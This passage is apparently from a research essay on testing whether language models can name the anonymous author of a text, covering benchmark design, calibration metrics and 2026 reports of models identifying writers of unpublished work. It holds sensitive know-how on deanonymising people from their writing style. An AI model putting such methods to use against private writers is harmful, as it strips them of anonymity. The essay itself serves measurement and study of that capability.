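The documents should be new to the model, because otherwise it may have memorized who wrote them. A published training cutoff isn't always enough to establish this. Desai and colleagues note that the cutoff generally covers only pretraining and that later training can add newer text, so they collected public documents from after the release of Claude Opus 5.5, one of their main test models. For a pure base model, an accurate cutoff should be enough. Private texts are another option. The largest set Desai and colleagues used was 15,136 reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference that had never made the reviews or the reviewers' names public.

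Checking the date field requires private or newly digitized texts written before the model's training cutoff. Documents from after the cutoff make the test unfair, because a model whose training data end in 2023 is very unlikely to write "2026", however well it can infer dates from prose.

The researcher then cuts each document just before its byline or signature and masks names, usernames and URLs in the rest. Such clues can help a model identify the author. Among the signed journal reviews that Desai and colleagues collected, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others. But masking also changes the document, since a page full of "[NAME]" looks like part of an anonymized dataset, so the unmasked version is worth running too.

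Topic is harder to remove. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each of 34 new papers on language processing and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. In 12% of cases, at least one of the two was an author of the paper. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When the model read the main text and had to name an author, it was right for 76% of the papers. The full text therefore helps, but not necessarily because of style, since it also contains citations and technical details. Stropkay and colleagues separated topic from style more directly by training their author models on either content words or function words (such as "the" and "of") alone. Both versions picked up patterns specific to each author, though less well than models trained on intact text.

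The test should cover a range of lengths. Fable 5.2 named the author for 14% of 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of 30 stories over 4,000 words, but the longer stories may have been by better-known writers. Cutting the same documents to 100, 200 and 400 words keeps the authors the same at each length, but placing the field after an excerpt wrongly implies that the document ends there. Testing a set of short, complete documents as well helps check whether this affects the results.

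Testing several templates, chosen in advance, shows how much the wording matters. A researcher who wants to pick the best template or tune a baseline correction can use half of the documents for that and keep the other half for the final test. The researcher also has to decide whether the answer key counts the printed value or the true author as correct.

The researcher should compare the probe's results with two baselines. A majority-class baseline always gives the most common answer, so if the most frequent author wrote 15% of the test comments, it is right 15% of the time. For a stylometric baseline, *Truesight* suggests feeding function-word frequencies, punctuation and sentence lengths into a simple classifier such as logistic regression. This classifier needs earlier writing by every candidate and can only choose among them. For a fair comparison, the researcher should limit the model's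 author field to the same names and rescale their probabilities.

A single accuracy figure also depends on whose writing is in the test, so you would learn little about other writers from a test made up of famous bloggers. Fable 5.2 named the account for 2% of Reddit comments by people with no other activity in the forum over the past year, 13% of those by people with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% of those by the most active group.

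### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of documents for which the model's most probable answer is correct. Log loss uses the probability of the correct answer v_i for each of the N documents:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(v_i | text_i, template)

To find the calibration error, the researcher groups the answers by their probability (the model's confidence) and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

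calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of documents in group b. For example, one author wrote seven of ten documents and a second author wrote the other three. A model gives its top answer a probability of 90% on five documents and is right on four of them. On the other five, it gives its top answer 60% and is right on three. The table compares this model with a more confident version that has the same top answers, and with a baseline that ignores the text and always gives 70% to the author who wrote seven.

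| Forecast | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, at 90% and 60% | 70% | 0.609 | 0.05 |
| Same answers, at 99% and 60% | 70% | 0.801 | 0.095 |
| Always 70% for the commoner author | 70% | 0.611 | 0 |

All three have the same accuracy. The baseline is perfectly calibrated without using the text, so a low calibration error doesn't show that a model can recognize any author. Log loss penalizes the overconfident version for its one bad mistake and shows that the first model is barely better than the baseline. Ten documents are far too few for a real test. With 1,000, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

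Less probable names matter in a metadata probe, so their probabilities need to be calibrated as well as the top answer's. In janus's test, " Beth" was the fourth choice, at 5.9%. To check such figures, a researcher would collect every name to which the model gave a probability between 4% and 8%, across many documents, and count how often those names were correct.

### Measurements so far

In a reply to janus, a LessWrong user reported informally testing whether GPT-3 could identify who wrote newly collected tweets from random accounts with more than 10,000 followers. The right account was among the top three answers in a double-digit percentage of cases. After roughly allowing for tweets that mentioned the account's own name or organization, the user guessed that accuracy was still about 10%. That would be far above chance, and the tweets were too new to have been in the training data. But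 the user didn't give the prompt or the number of tweets. With 50 tweets, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points. The user also didn't allow for topic, which could give away the account because many large accounts probably tweet mainly about one subject.

*Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested whether a model could infer authors' traits instead of their names. It gave GPT-3.5-turbo essays of about 300 words from 2012 dating profiles and asked questions such as whether the author was male or female. It graded the model's probabilities with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth and runs from 0 (best) to 2. The baseline assigns each label a probability equal to its share of the population.

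| Trait | Baseline accuracy | Model accuracy | Baseline Brier | Model Brier | Model Brier, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Education | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The 67% accuracy for sexuality was below the baseline of 93%. The recalibrated scores come from isotonic regression, which adjusts the probabilities to fit how often the answers were right while keeping their order. For gender, this improved the Brier score a lot but barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the model ranked the essays well but was overconfident. Some of the figures are inconsistent. If 93% of the authors had the same label, a baseline using the population shares should have a Brier score of about 0.13,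 not 0.29, so it is unclear whether the recalibrated score of 0.18 for sexuality was better than the baseline.

As a control, the study left out profiles with words that gave away the author's gender, and accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. A second control used student essays too recent to be in the training data, and accuracy was 80%. Memorization may explain part of that drop, but the students were also writing on set topics, while the dating profiles were about their authors. The study avoided log loss because the model sometimes assigned 100% probability to a wrong label, which makes the loss infinite. Because the study asked a chat model questions, it didn't test a metadata field.

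*Truesight* proposed a more thorough benchmark in 2026, called TruesightBench. It would test whether models can infer an author's traits and pick the author from a fixed list of candidates. It would also run altered versions of each text, separate private writers from public ones, and compare the models with human judges. The author posted the proposal without results and didn't expect to do the work for at least a year. The benchmark deliberately excludes naming an author without a list of candidates, which is what filling in an open "Author:" field requires.

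### Are base models calibrated?

The best evidence comes from question answering. Nakkiran and colleagues showed models five solved examples followed by a question, drew 50 answers at temperature 1, and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics, with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but calibration on mathematics was poor when the models reasoned step by step first.

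Their explanation is that training removes easy mistakes. If a model gives its answers 70% probability but is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making every wording of those answers less probable. It can learn this correction only if it can estimate how probable each answer is before it starts writing. That is plausible when the answer is the name of a capital city but not when it takes a long calculation, and a short author or date field seems closer to the first case.

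Nobody seems to have run this test on metadata fields, and there are reasons to expect worse results. Nakkiran and colleagues predict calibration only for material like the training data, and a text followed by a label that rarely follows such texts may not be similar enough. The models that Imran and colleagues tested also underweighted the text when the name came last, which would make the probabilities of names wrong. A test set with a different mix of authors from the training data would also worsen calibration.

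Results from chat models are a poor substitute for this check. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, training on example answers did little harm to calibration, but further training on preferred and rejected answers made the model overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence on exam questions even after training on examples alone. The two studies measured calibration differently, so both results may be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-trained models only in a chat format, so it was unclear how much of the overconfidence came from the format.

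### What the 2026 cases show

Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from the start of an unpublished column in April 2026, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers for the same passage. Identifying her from a fantasy novel took Claude about 500 words. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that columnist Megan McArdle found Claude could identify her from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. Memorization can't explain these results, since the texts were unpublished.

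Other explanations are harder to rule out. When Claude failed to identify a friend of Piper's from messages in a private channel, it named two other members, including Piper. Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that Piper is famous enough to stand for the style of her whole niche. If so, a model could identify her correctly by recognizing the niche, and would also name her as the author of text by less famous people who write the same way.

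*Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) described a much less prominent writer's success with the same model. An update to the LessWrong version reported a success rate of about 90% on the first day and 15% on the next. Some readers replicated the result with their own writing and others couldn't. One reader found that the chat application was giving the model the user's approximate location, even in incognito mode. Another pointed out that if a thousand people tried this every week and ten succeeded, only those ten might write about it, and asked for a hit rate over dozens of writers.

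Desai and colleagues provided one seven months later, with 18,677 texts. They ran nearly all of them through the developers' APIs to keep account details out of the prompt. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of the ICML reviews. They also ran the Reddit comments through the model five times. Overall accuracy stayed between 30% and 31%, but the model gave the same name all five times for only a third of the comments. It was right every time for 25% and wrong every time for 63%, so when its answer changed, it was usually from one wrong name to another.

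These results show that a network can link unseen prose to a person, most strongly when that person has published a lot, but they don't measure how well a base model would fill in a field. The chat models could reason before answering, and for accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, more reasoning raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. A base model has to choose the first token of the name immediately after the label. Its confidence also isn't the same quantity as the confidence a chat model states. Fable 5.2 stated an average confidence of 17% on the public texts and was right on 27%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated the highest confidence and did very poorly.

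DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in that comparison with public weights, named 5% of the ICML reviewers. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) likewise found that open models attributed texts poorly when the prompt contained only the candidates' names. But prompting may understate what such models can do. Using models of similar size, Miralles-González and colleagues were much better at deciding whether two texts had the same author when they used log probabilities instead of prompts. Gwern (2025), in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, argues that sampled answers can prove that a model knows something but not that it doesn't. So when a field fails a validation test, the result is only a lower limit on what the model could infer.

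### Comparing predictions with the training data

When a model's training data is public, a researcher can also check whether the model's prior matches the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the OLMo 2 models as fully open. Search tools such as infini-gram make it practical to count word sequences in the data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used infini-gram to do this for models' own training data and compared the resulting probabilities with the models' predictions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) offers exact search on an even larger scale, and such a search could also show whether a test document, or a copy of it, was in the training data.

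For a metadata field, the researcher could take 1,000 documents that contain "Posted by" and come from the same sources but weren't used in training, cut each one after those words, and average the probabilities the model gives to "admin". If "admin" follows in 300 of them, the average should be about 30%. An average of 45% would mean the model overestimates how common "admin" is, since the standard error of the 30% share is only 1.4 points.

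Counting every appearance of a name is less useful than counting bylines, because people can write often about someone who has written very little. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) and *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) both relate such counts to what models know about facts, but the counts don't measure how many documents a person wrote. Desai and colleagues counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, an open training corpus that stood in for Fable 5.2's secret training data. The count had a correlation of only 0.31 with how often Fable recognized the reviewer. With an open model, a researcher could count the bylines that remain in the training text after cleaning, which removes many of them.
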